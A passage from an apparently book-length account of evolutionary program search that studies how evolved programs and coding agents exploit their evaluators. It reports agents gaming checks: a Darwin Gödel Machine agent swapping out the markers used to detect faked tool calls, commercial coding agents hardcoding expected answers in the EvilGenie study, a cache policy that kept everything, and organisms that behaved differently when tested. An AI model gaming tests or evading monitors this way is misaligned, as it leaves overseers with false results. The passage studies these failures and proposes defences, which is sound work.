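Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off. Another version had no archive and built each new agent from the latest working one, so a bad change handicapped every later agent. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. With the archive, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents. Avida's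 populations had likewise sometimes reached EQU through a harmful mutation.

The gain is too large for luck alone to explain, but luck probably adds a little to the reported best score. If an agent solves 40 percent of tasks on average, its score will typically differ from that average by about 6 percentage points on a sample of 60 tasks and 3.5 on a sample of 200. Choosing the top scorer among dozens of agents favors lucky ones, and the final score comes from tasks that were also used to select agents.

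The transfer tests are therefore more convincing. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. The evolved code also raised scores with other language models, from 19 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23 to 33 percent with o3-mini.

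A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead guides evolution with a measure that covers a whole *clade* (an agent and its descendants), according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent with a mediocre score of its own can still be worth breeding from if its descendants do well.

### Selecting on a faulty benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench that people filtered so that every task should be solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the subset's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

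That makes at least 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the set. If every agent fails them, they do little harm to selection, because they lower every score by the same amount and don't change the ranking.

Faulty tasks distort selection when some agents pass them. A test that rejects correct solutions may still accept the one its author had in mind, and an agent can produce that solution by guessing or by remembering the published fix. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 16 of them faulty. Agent A solves 60 of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. Agent B solves only 55 sound tasks but passes 8 faulty ones from memory. B scores 63 and A scores 60, so selection favors the worse programmer. In the earlier model of a score as u + e, the points from faulty tasks are the exploit term, e.

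The danger grows as agents improve. Once nearly all agents solve the sound tasks, most of the remaining variation in scores comes from the faulty ones, so selection mainly favors agents that score well on those. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped at 50 percent, with many sound tasks still unsolved, and its gains carried over to Polyglot. Faulty tests therefore probably explain little of its improvement. The danger would be much greater for a later system that used the same benchmark to choose between agents scoring above 80 percent.

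### Programs that evolve against one another

Programs can also be tested against each other instead of on a fixed benchmark. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including an opponent's code, and it kills an opponent by making it execute an invalid instruction. In each step of a battle, the survivors divide a fixed number of points equally, so a warrior that kills its only opponent halfway through ends with three times as many points as its opponent.

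A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the warriors. The first experiment evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 steps per run. Warriors taken straight from the model, without evolution, beat 1.7 percent of the human ones on average, and the best of eight samples together beat 22.1 percent. The evolved specialists together beat 89.1 percent and beat or tied 96.3 percent. This comparison is a poor test of evolution because it sets eight samples against runs of 1,000 steps. The specialists were also narrow, each beating or tying only 27.9 percent of the human warriors on average.

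Each round of the second experiment evolved a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds, starting from one of 96 human warriors. A champion's score was the number of human warriors it could beat or tie, out of a fixed set of 317 that were not part of the contest. The average score rose over the rounds, so a changing set of opponents produced more general warriors. One of the best beat 80 percent of the set and tied another 4 percent. Champions from different starting points also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied.

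Keeping past opponents reduced cycling, as expected from the earlier discussion of co-evolution. The number of rock-paper-scissors triples among warriors fell by 77 percent when the history held ten champions instead of only the latest one.

### How much of the work evolution does

A language model can write a good program without evolving it from earlier ones. Crediting evolution with a result therefore requires comparing the evolutionary system with asking the model many times and keeping the best answer. Novikov and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which the model got the same starting program every time. The full system did better on both tasks they tested, matrix multiplication and sphere packing, over three runs each.

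Oved, Pony and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, in October 2026. They ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination, using gpt-5-mini. As a baseline, they generated 8,000 independent programs for each task from the task description alone.

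Oved and colleagues argue that the usual comparison, at equal numbers of programs, is unfair. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent and part of the archive, so generating one new program uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample uses 4,000 to 6,000. For the same number of tokens, sampling should get about six attempts for each one that evolution gets. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's, with the range over the three systems. Oved and colleagues first removed programs that had exploited the evaluators, including one that would have made evolution look five times better than sampling.

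| Task | Equal numbers of programs | Equal tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread points in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Pack circles into a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Send data between clouds cheaply | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Schedule database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Schedule work for language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same number of tokens, evolution performs better by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. The other three are all on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program keeps improving it.

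Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolution is often "an accounting artifact". Their table supports only part of this. In 11 of the 15 combinations, evolution was already within 5 percent of independent sampling when both produced the same number of programs, and comparing them at equal numbers of tokens adds only one more combination. Extra samples had stopped helping much, as the last doubling of their number improved the best score by between 0 and 3.6 percent, depending on the task. More importantly, on four of the five tasks, gpt-5-mini could get nearly as far without building on earlier programs.

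This result may not generalize. The comparison covers only about the first fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used, because the pool of samples runs out there, and evolution was still improving at that point. The result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, results on the two mathematical tasks were similar, but with gemini-2.5-flash, evolution's average advantage on the three systems tasks was 30 percent at equal tokens. On the cloud task, where the advantage had been near zero, it was 53 to 59 percent.

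Someone who wants a decent scheduler can ignore a 2 percent advantage, but a much smaller improvement can break a mathematical record. AlphaEvolve set a record for one circle-packing problem by raising the total of the radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358, an improvement of less than 0.1 percent.

Independent sampling lacks inheritance but still uses selection, because the evaluator picks the best of thousands of programs. The study therefore casts doubt on the value of building on past programs for some tasks, but not on the need for an evaluator.

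Other researchers in 2026 tried to gain more from each program. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each island to an agent that can run its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring. In one task, a program must pack items into bins as they arrive. The agent never sees the 100 sequences of items used for scoring, but it knows how they were generated and can make similar ones to practice on. It can run up to ten experiments per submission.

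Peng and colleagues compared this system with an otherwise identical one that could not run experiments, and with OpenEvolve. On two scheduling and packing tasks, with three language models, the experimenting agents produced the best programs on average, including on new test cases. They also needed far fewer formal evaluations to match the other systems' final quality, although whether they were cheaper overall depended on the model and the budget. Peng and colleagues also cite Vesper, a system that, with a fixed number of tokens, did better by reasoning longer about fewer programs than by making more programs.

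### Why a cheap evaluator matters

Both evolution and independent sampling depend on testing many programs. Suppose a search needs to test 5,000. If each test takes one second, the search takes less than an hour and a half on one machine. If each test takes 100 hours of computing, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible for AlphaEvolve, the total is half a million hours, and only a large company could pay for it. If an expert has to spend an hour on each program, the search takes two and a half years of full-time work.

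An evaluator that takes little compute to run also makes an unreliable model usable. In the study by Oved and colleagues, 38 percent of gpt-5-mini's independent programs for the cloud task failed with an error. On the Heilbronn problem, only 1,612 of Claude Haiku's 8,000 attempts produced a valid program. The failures wasted tokens but did no other harm, because the evaluator rejected them automatically.

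Mathematical constructions suit these methods especially well, because checking one is much easier than finding it. To confirm that 593 spheres fit around a central sphere, a computer has to check that each touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap. By contrast, Novikov and colleagues place problems that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. They allow a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, but then selection will also favor programs that the model overrates.

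An evaluator that takes little compute to run may still take a long time to design. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with the system, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it reliably led to valid solutions. The two accounts may describe different kinds of problems, since a known mathematical record, unlike most other work, comes with a precise definition of "better".

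Google has offered AlphaEvolve as a generally available cloud service since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement. The service includes the language models, the program database and the software that writes the prompts. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that customers have to supply the evaluator because the right measures depend on each customer's business.

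## Programs that exploit the score or the evaluator

Programs can evolve to exploit mistakes in their evaluator. The score may leave out part of the goal, the simulator may produce incorrect results, or a program may be able to change the files or records that determine its score. Each problem needs a different defence. Lehman and colleagues collected many of the best-known cases.

### When the score leaves out part of the goal

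In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. When a tower topples, its center moves sideways by about half its height, so a tower 20 meters tall could average 1 meter per second just by falling, and a taller one would do better. Sims solved this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring, so that towers fell before the test started.

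Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but sometimes a tall tower that stood still, because its center of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some runs produced a creature made of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air, which earned almost ten times the score of earlier jumps. Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched the creatures move.

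A good jump increased both scores, but so did being tall. A third score could use the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment, which would exclude the tower and give the pole a low score. Even then, a tall creature might score well by pulling in long legs as it fell.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg, the program-repair system described earlier, a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another project, the evaluator limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none.

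The defence is to have the evaluator check every property that the designer takes for granted. For sorting, this takes three steps:

1. If the evaluator checks only the order, an empty list passes.
2. If it also checks the length, a list of zeros of the right length passes.
3. If it checks that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, only a correctly sorted list passes.

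A limit on elapsed time, in place of processor time, would also exclude the programs that slept.

Few tasks can be fully specified by a short list of properties. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as seemingly optimal designs from an earlier search. It met all the formal requirements, but one lens was more than 20 meters thick. Designers can check only the assumptions they notice, and experts often don't notice the ones they all share.

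Programs can also exploit what the test cases leave out. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its last action. The researchers fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

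### When the simulator is wrong

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for a brake that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

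He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were producing forces too large for the computer to store, and such numbers can roll over to zero. A 16-bit whole number, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives 0. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, which earned a perfect score. Rewarding low force was sensible in this case, because low force is desirable, but the score was calculated from a false number.

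One defence is to check the simulator's numbers against each other. An aircraft that lands at 60 meters per second and stops within 100 meters must decelerate at an average of 18 meters per second squared, however the brake works. An evaluator that compared the recorded force with the aircraft's motion would have rejected a force of zero. Lehman and colleagues also advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, as Krcah did.

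Each check catches only one kind of error, and a simulator can have many. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first results put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Some of these errors come from shortcuts that make a simulator fast. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, and the repeated pushes moved the robots along. To prevent this, the researchers had to increase the damping at the ground, raise the minimum robot size and change how the simulator calculated its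 time steps.

Designers can't avoid all such shortcuts, because evolution needs a fast evaluator. But they can rerun the highest-scoring programs in a slower, more accurate simulator. A program that relies on a shortcut will lose much of its score there, unless both simulators have the same fault.

### When a program can change what scores it

In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files. Without them, the evaluator gave every program a perfect score, so a correct program would have had no advantage.

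Isolating the evaluator prevents programs from reading or changing its files. Each program runs in an environment without access to them, and a separate process compares the program's output with the correct answers. The evaluator should also stop with an error if any of its files is missing.

An isolated program must still produce output, and that output can do damage. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by making moves extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include those squares, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The network had no access to its opponents' code or files. A limit on move coordinates would have prevented the crashes.

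Isolation is harder if the score depends on records that the program itself produces. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system from the previous section in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that in very long conversations, the language model inside an agent sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. Some of these made-up results reported passing tests that had never run. The researchers tried to evolve agents that didn't do this.

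To detect fake tool use, the researchers had each agent's code put special markers in the record of every genuine tool call. A model that imitated such a record would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a fake. An agent could earn up to 2 points on each of three tasks, one for producing no fakes and one for using tools every time. In 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67 honestly, by methods such as deleting fake tool calls from the model's text. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by replacing the markers with a different record format, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still fake tool use, but its fakes no longer contained the markers the evaluator used to detect them.

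Sakana AI, which built the system with a university lab, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the researchers caught the removal because the archive records every change. They had also hidden the checking code from the agents. Zhang and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent when agents could see that code, but give no figures. Hiding the code evidently makes exploits less frequent but does not prevent them.

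A more reliable solution would be to have code outside the agent run the tools and write the record, so that no agent could change the markers. An evaluator has more to rely on when a system can rewrite less of itself, but this also restricts what can evolve. In this case, agents could no longer improve how they call tools and record the results.

### A cache that kept everything

The experiment in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how an exploit gets into a modern system. When a language model reads a prompt, it caches intermediate results for every token. For a long prompt, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that decide which cache entries to discard. The evaluator discarded the entries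 that a program rejected and then tested the model on RULER, a benchmark of finding information in long texts.

Each program rates the entries and then selects k of them, where k is the number it may keep. The selection has two steps:

1. Reorder the list of entries so that the k with the highest ratings come last.
2. Cut off everything before those k and return the rest.

In two of four runs, a mutation removed the second step, which discarded entries. A program that was supposed to keep 12 of 100 entries, for example, now reordered and returned all 100. The evaluator never counted the returned entries, so the model kept its whole cache and answered as well as it would have without the program.

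The researchers became suspicious because the scores were almost the same as with no compression, although the programs should have discarded 88 percent of the entries. They checked and found that the programs had kept every entry. They then restored the missing step and retested the programs.

| Policy, told to discard 88 percent | Score with the exploit | Score after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
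| Best program of one run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Best program of another run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| ChunkKV, an existing method designed by people | – | 69.2 |
| The researchers' own best policy | – | 84.6 |
| No compression, for comparison | – | 95.7 |

The score of 27.0 suggests another problem with exploits. When a program keeps everything, its ratings don't affect its score. Selection then can't remove mutations that make the ratings worse, so the program can end up with very little besides the exploit.

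Poudel and colleagues patched the evaluator to check that a program returns exactly the permitted number of entries, and that every entry exists and appears only once. The evaluator rejects as invalid any program that fails this check. A penalty would be weaker, because a large enough gain elsewhere could offset it.

The patch may still leave a loophole. Some policies keep or discard whole chunks of text, so they can't always match the permitted number exactly. Poudel and colleagues describe looser conditions for these policies. The entries must exist and not repeat, and each text in a batch must keep the same nonzero number of entries. A policy that kept every chunk would meet these conditions. An upper limit on the number of chunks would exclude it.

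The exploit returned in a longer run of 1,500 steps, even though the selection code was now outside the part that programs were supposed to edit. At step 1,073 the best program scored 90.7 when discarding 83 percent of the entries, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' best policy, and it relied on the same three measurements. By step 1,264 a program that scored 95.6 had replaced it. A mutation had rewritten the "locked" code and removed the same step from it as before.

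Only a pair of comments in the file marked the area the language model was permitted to edit. OpenEvolve's standard instructions to the model didn't mention them, and the code that applied the model's edits didn't check where each edit fell. Poudel and colleagues trace both failures to the same missing check on the number of entries, so the second exploit did not get past the patch. They propose about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the permitted area, a sentence in the instructions stating the limits, and a check for programs that keep everything.

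Edit limits would have stopped the second exploit but not the first, which was in code that programs were allowed to change. The check on the number of entries would have stopped both. Unlike a lock on the selection code, it also lets programs find a better way to select entries. Edit limits are more useful for protecting code that no program has a good reason to change, such as the code that measures the result.

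Evolutionary systems differ in whether they check that a program is correct before letting it reproduce. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied such systems on computer-systems problems. They note that OpenEvolve has no such check, while ShinkaEvolve breeds only from correct programs. Across 20 combinations of task and language model, OpenEvolve had the best result in nine and ShinkaEvolve in eight. The check therefore did not obviously hurt results, although the two systems also differ in other ways. Cheng and colleagues write that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators", and the check protects only against errors that someone has included in the definition of "correct".

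### Why one exploit can take over

Suppose one program in a population of 1,000 has an exploit that gives it the highest score, and the computer chooses parents by tournaments of seven. The program wins every tournament it enters. If copying is exact, its share of the population grows on average as follows:

| Generation | Share with the exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.8% |
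| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | Practically 100% |

A legitimate program with the highest score would spread just as fast as an exploit, but a better legitimate program could later replace it. An exploit can achieve a score that legitimate programs can't match. No policy that really discards 88 percent of a cache is likely to score as well as one that keeps the full cache, so once programs that keep everything have appeared, selection no longer favors legitimate improvements.

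Exploits may also be easier to reach than good policies. A single edit removed the selection step in the cache programs, but four runs of 500 steps each failed to find the kind of ratings that made the researchers' best policy work.

An archive slows the takeover but may not prevent it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that solves a share α of the tasks and has n working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

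1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent without children has a weight of 0.05 if it solves 20 percent of the tasks, 0.50 if it solves half, and 0.99 if an exploit takes it to 95 percent. A first child halves its parent's weight, but a child that inherits the exploit has its own weight of 0.99, so the two together have 1.48. A lineage of 20 agents with this exploit has a combined weight of at least 10, while 20 childless agents that solve 20 percent of the tasks have less than 1 between them. Agents with a perfect score can't become parents, so an exploit can spread from an agent that it takes to 95 percent, but not from one that it takes to 100 percent.

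Exploits can also spread through a language model's prompts. OpenEvolve's prompts, like AlphaEvolve's, include other programs from the archive, and if one of those programs contains an exploit, the model can copy it into a lineage that didn't have it.

In the long cache run, the search discarded the legitimate program from step 1,073 after the exploit appeared. The researchers could still report that program because they had a record of the run. Designers who save their earlier programs can rescore them after fixing an evaluator and continue from the best legitimate one. If they save only the current population, it may contain no legitimate programs.

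### Held-out tests and model judges

Checks on assumed properties only catch exploits that someone has anticipated. To find others, a designer can hold back some tests, or have a second language model read each program before it may reproduce. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared the two methods on coding agents working on 154 difficult programming-contest problems. The agents could read and change both the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30 percent of the tests for each problem, up to ten. Language-model judges read the problem and the final code, and a person reviewed the solutions that any method had flagged.

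Nine of the problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. On these, the three commercial agents wrote expected answers directly into their code 22 to 44 percent of the time. Outright cheating was much rarer on the other 145 problems.

| Agent, on 145 unambiguous problems | Outright cheating | Shortcuts that don't solve the general problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
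| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 0% |

On the unambiguous problems, eight solutions from Codex and Claude Code passed the visible tests by cheating or by a shortcut. The held-out tests flagged five of them. The other three were shortcuts that passed all the tests because the tests covered the problem poorly. The held-out tests also flagged four legitimate solutions, from across all three agents, that were too slow or failed in an unusual case.

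Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to the judges' verdicts. That is fair for detecting cheating, but the tests look more useful for choosing parents. The tests wrongly flagged four solutions as cheating, but those solutions were still incorrect, so an evolutionary system should reject them.

Held-out tests cannot detect some exploits. The cache programs did well on the small sample used during evolution and also scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, because a model with its whole cache does well on any question. Only a check on a different property, the number of cache entries, could reveal the problem.

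GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes when judging the unambiguous problems, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm but missed no known case of cheating. But the test included only 12 confirmed cases, so even a judge that caught all of them could have a true miss rate of up to about 22 percent. The reviewers also assumed that unflagged solutions were honest after spot-checking only some of them, so an exploit that escaped every detection method would probably not count as a miss.

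Contest problems are also short and precisely stated. Gabor and colleagues cite less favorable results on larger tasks, including an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, an organization that tests AI models. In that evaluation, the judge missed 16.7 percent of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the honest work.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how badly a language model can judge whether code is correct. The study repeated an earlier evaluation of a small language model and two further-trained versions of it on 421 Python problems. A larger model judged the answers without running them. In the first evaluation, less than 1 percent of each version's answers were invalid Python. In the repeat, this was still true of the original model, but 63 and 67 percent of the trained versions' answers were invalid, mostly because of an extra closing bracket. Yet for the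 worse of the two, the share of problems on which the judge approved at least one of 32 answers fell only from 96.7 to 94.0 percent.

The next table gives results for 128 answers per problem in the second evaluation.

| | Original model | Worse of the trained versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that are valid Python | 99.6% | 33.1% |
| Problems with an answer the judge approves | 97.2% | 96.4% |
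| Problems with an answer the judge approves that is also valid Python | 97.2% | 66.5% |
| Problems with an answer that passes the tests when run | 44.2% | 28.3% |

The scores in the last row are low partly because many problems didn't specify the function name the tests would use. Comparing the columns is more informative. The two models' scores differ clearly when the code is run, but hardly at all when the judge rates it.

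The judge approved 61 percent of the invalid answers, compared with 83 percent of the valid ones. As a result, 59 percent of the answers it approved from the damaged model could not run. If an evolutionary system had used this judge alone to choose parents from those answers, most of the parents would have been broken. Python's syntax check would have removed them with very little computation.

Fetanat could not determine why the trained versions deteriorated, and the study doesn't show that they had learned to deceive the judge. The study covers a single incident with one family of models, but it does show that a judge's approval can stay high while the code gets much worse.

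The two studies are compatible because their judges had different tasks. The judges in *EvilGenie* had a description of common ways to cheat and looked for signs of them. Fetanat's judge had to decide whether a program was correct, which is harder to do by reading. A sensible evolutionary system would therefore run quick automatic checks first, then the tests, and use a judge only on programs that pass both. The judge would then have to recognise suspicious code, but wouldn't also have to establish that the code works.

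Neither study used its judge to control which programs reproduce, and judges may do worse in that role. Suppose a judge misses one exploit in six, as METR's did, and a run produces ten different exploits. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the judge is 84 percent. Copies of that exploit can then fill the population, because they contain the same code that the judge approved. Over time, the surviving exploits will be the kind the judge misses. A designer can guard against this by having a different judge, or a person, inspect the top programs without letting the results affect selection. As with held-out tests, this stops working once someone uses the results to choose programs.

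### How common exploits are

The collection by Lehman and colleagues can't show how often evolution produces exploits. They asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs that went as planned. Their informed opinion is that a gap between the intended score and the actual one is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers, but they leave it to future work to measure how common such surprises are.

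The published record has the opposite bias and underreports exploits, because researchers usually fix the evaluator, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. The collection is therefore good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of systems, from robot simulators to program repair, and designers can use it to decide where to look for them.

More recent studies report some counts, but these are also hard to generalize from. Two of Poudel and colleagues' four runs ended in an exploit, but both exploits relied on the same missing check, so they are evidence of only one faulty evaluator. *EvilGenie* reports rates for a known number of attempts, but its designers made cheating easy in its test setting.

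Even a reliable estimate of the exploit rate per program could give a false sense of security. If 0.7 percent of new programs contained an exploit, independently of one another, a run that produced 1,000 programs would almost certainly include at least one exploit. Whether that exploit spread would depend on how much it raised the score.

Exploits are probably more common than they look, because one that raised a score by only 2 percent would have looked like ordinary progress. Researchers investigated the known cases because the results were too good to believe: Feldt's controllers were nearly perfect almost at once, Krcah's jumps improved almost tenfold, and the cache programs matched a cache with nothing removed.

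## Programs that behave differently when tested

A designer can keep an unwanted trait out of a population by testing every new program for it and deleting the programs that show it. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once did this to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. They did so anyway, and his test failed to detect it.

### Ofria's experiment

Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to a high mutation rate. They can become sturdier, as in survival of the flattest, but they can also copy themselves faster by performing the tasks that Avida rewards. To study sturdiness separately, Ofria tried to block every gain in speed. Lehman and colleagues describe the procedure:

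1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in a separate test environment.
2. It measured how fast the mutant copied itself there.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying rates should therefore never have risen. They stayed level at first, but then they started to climb.

Ofria eventually realized that his test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers, while the main environment supplied random ones. Organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test's numbers. An organism that makes no copies is not faster than its parent, so the system did not remove it, and in the main environment it copied itself at full speed. If the inputs were 32 bits long, as in the EQU experiment, stopping at one particular number would have barely slowed an organism's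 copying there, because a random input matches that number only about once in four billion times.

The magazine Discover (2005), which interviewed Ofria, gives a slightly different version, in which the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. They would also have passed the test that way, because an organism that performs no tasks earns no extra speed.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test, and if it survived, it could copy itself faster afterwards.

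Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and immediately eliminating any organism that would have out-copied its ancestors. This worked because he was now measuring copying speed in the population itself, the only place where copying fast benefits an organism. The method suits a trait like copying speed, which the computer can record for every organism and which does no damage before the system reacts. It would be much less useful against a program that does harm in a single action.

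The account is first-hand but omits how many runs Ofria made and how often the behavior evolved. A second example comes from a different system, in which Cicala and colleagues' programs halted only during the test.

### What removal selects for

This result could arise without any intent, although Ofria told Discover that the organisms had tricked him. Mutations produced organisms that responded differently to the test, and the system deleted those that copied faster during it. Any imperfect control on reproduction favors programs that get past it, because those are the ones that leave descendants.

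It helps to treat showing a trait in use and showing it in a test as two traits. The earlier formula for traits that change together then gives

change in use = G₁₁·β₁ + G₁₂·β₂

β₁ is positive, because the trait brings more descendants in use, and β₂ is negative, because the test removes programs that show it there. G₁₂ measures how closely the two traits go together. As an illustration, let both traits have an inherited variance of 0.04, and let β₁ be 1 and β₂ be −3. The table shows how much the average tendency to show the trait changes in one generation.

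| Correlation between test and use | Change in the test | Change in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0 | −0.12 | +0.04 |

If no program can respond to any difference between test and use, the correlation is 1, and selecting against programs that show the trait is the same as selecting against programs that have it. In this example, the trait spreads in use once the correlation falls below one third. This does not show in the test results, which improve fastest in the last row, where the test has no effect on what programs do in use.

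The correlation can also fall during a run. Programs that show the trait in use but not in the test leave the most descendants, so they become more common and the test predicts behavior in use less well. A test that worked at first can therefore stop working without being changed, which fits the delay before Ofria's copying rates began to rise.

### How much repeated testing helps

Random inputs prevent programs from recognizing a test by its numbers, but a program can still pass by chance. The following model is an illustration and does not use Ofria's data. A program shows the trait with probability p on every occasion, whether in a test or in use. The evaluator runs n independent tests and deletes any program that shows the trait even once, so the program survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it survives, it gains in proportion to p. Its expected gain is therefore

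p·(1 − p)ⁿ

A higher p increases the gain but lowers the chance of surviving to collect it. The slope of this expression is zero when 1 − p = n·p, so the expected gain is greatest at p = 1/(n + 1).

| Tests | Most successful p | Chance of passing | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 41% | 0.082 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 39% | 0.039 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 37% | 0.004 |

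More tests make the trait rarer and less rewarding, but no number of tests eliminates the gain. The most successful type also never becomes easy to catch, because at least 37 percent of such programs pass no matter how many tests there are.

The model assumes that programs inherit p exactly and that the tests are independent, but a thousand tests with the same fixed input could amount to only one. The model also includes only the gain from the trait, as if a program without the trait left no descendants. This assumption is why the advantage never disappears.

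Suppose instead that a program without the trait leaves one descendant on average, and one that always shows it would leave 1 + s if nobody tested it. With n tests in every generation, a program leaves

(1 − p)ⁿ·(1 + s·p)

descendants on average. Once n is at least s, programs that never show the trait do best. If the trait doubles the number of descendants, s is 1, and one test per generation is enough. If it multiplies them by 32, as EQU multiplied processor time in Avida, s is 31. With nine tests, the most successful p is then about 0.07, and programs of that type still leave 1.65 times as many descendants as programs without the trait. Removing the advantage takes 31 tests.

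The tests also have to continue in every generation. Ofria's system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so it never tested exact copies of a survivor. Suppose a group of organisms performs a speed-doubling task half the time. One test removes half of them, but the rest copy themselves on average 1.5 times as fast as organisms that never perform the task. After two generations of exact copying, the group has 0.5 × 1.5², or about 1.13, times as many descendants as an equal group of those organisms. This may be why random inputs alone didn't solve his problem.

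A designer can therefore make a test more effective in two ways, by running more independent tests on each generation or by reducing what a program gains from the trait in use. Ofria's final rule did the second, because an organism that copied faster than its ancestors no longer left more descendants.

### Weeds that resemble crops

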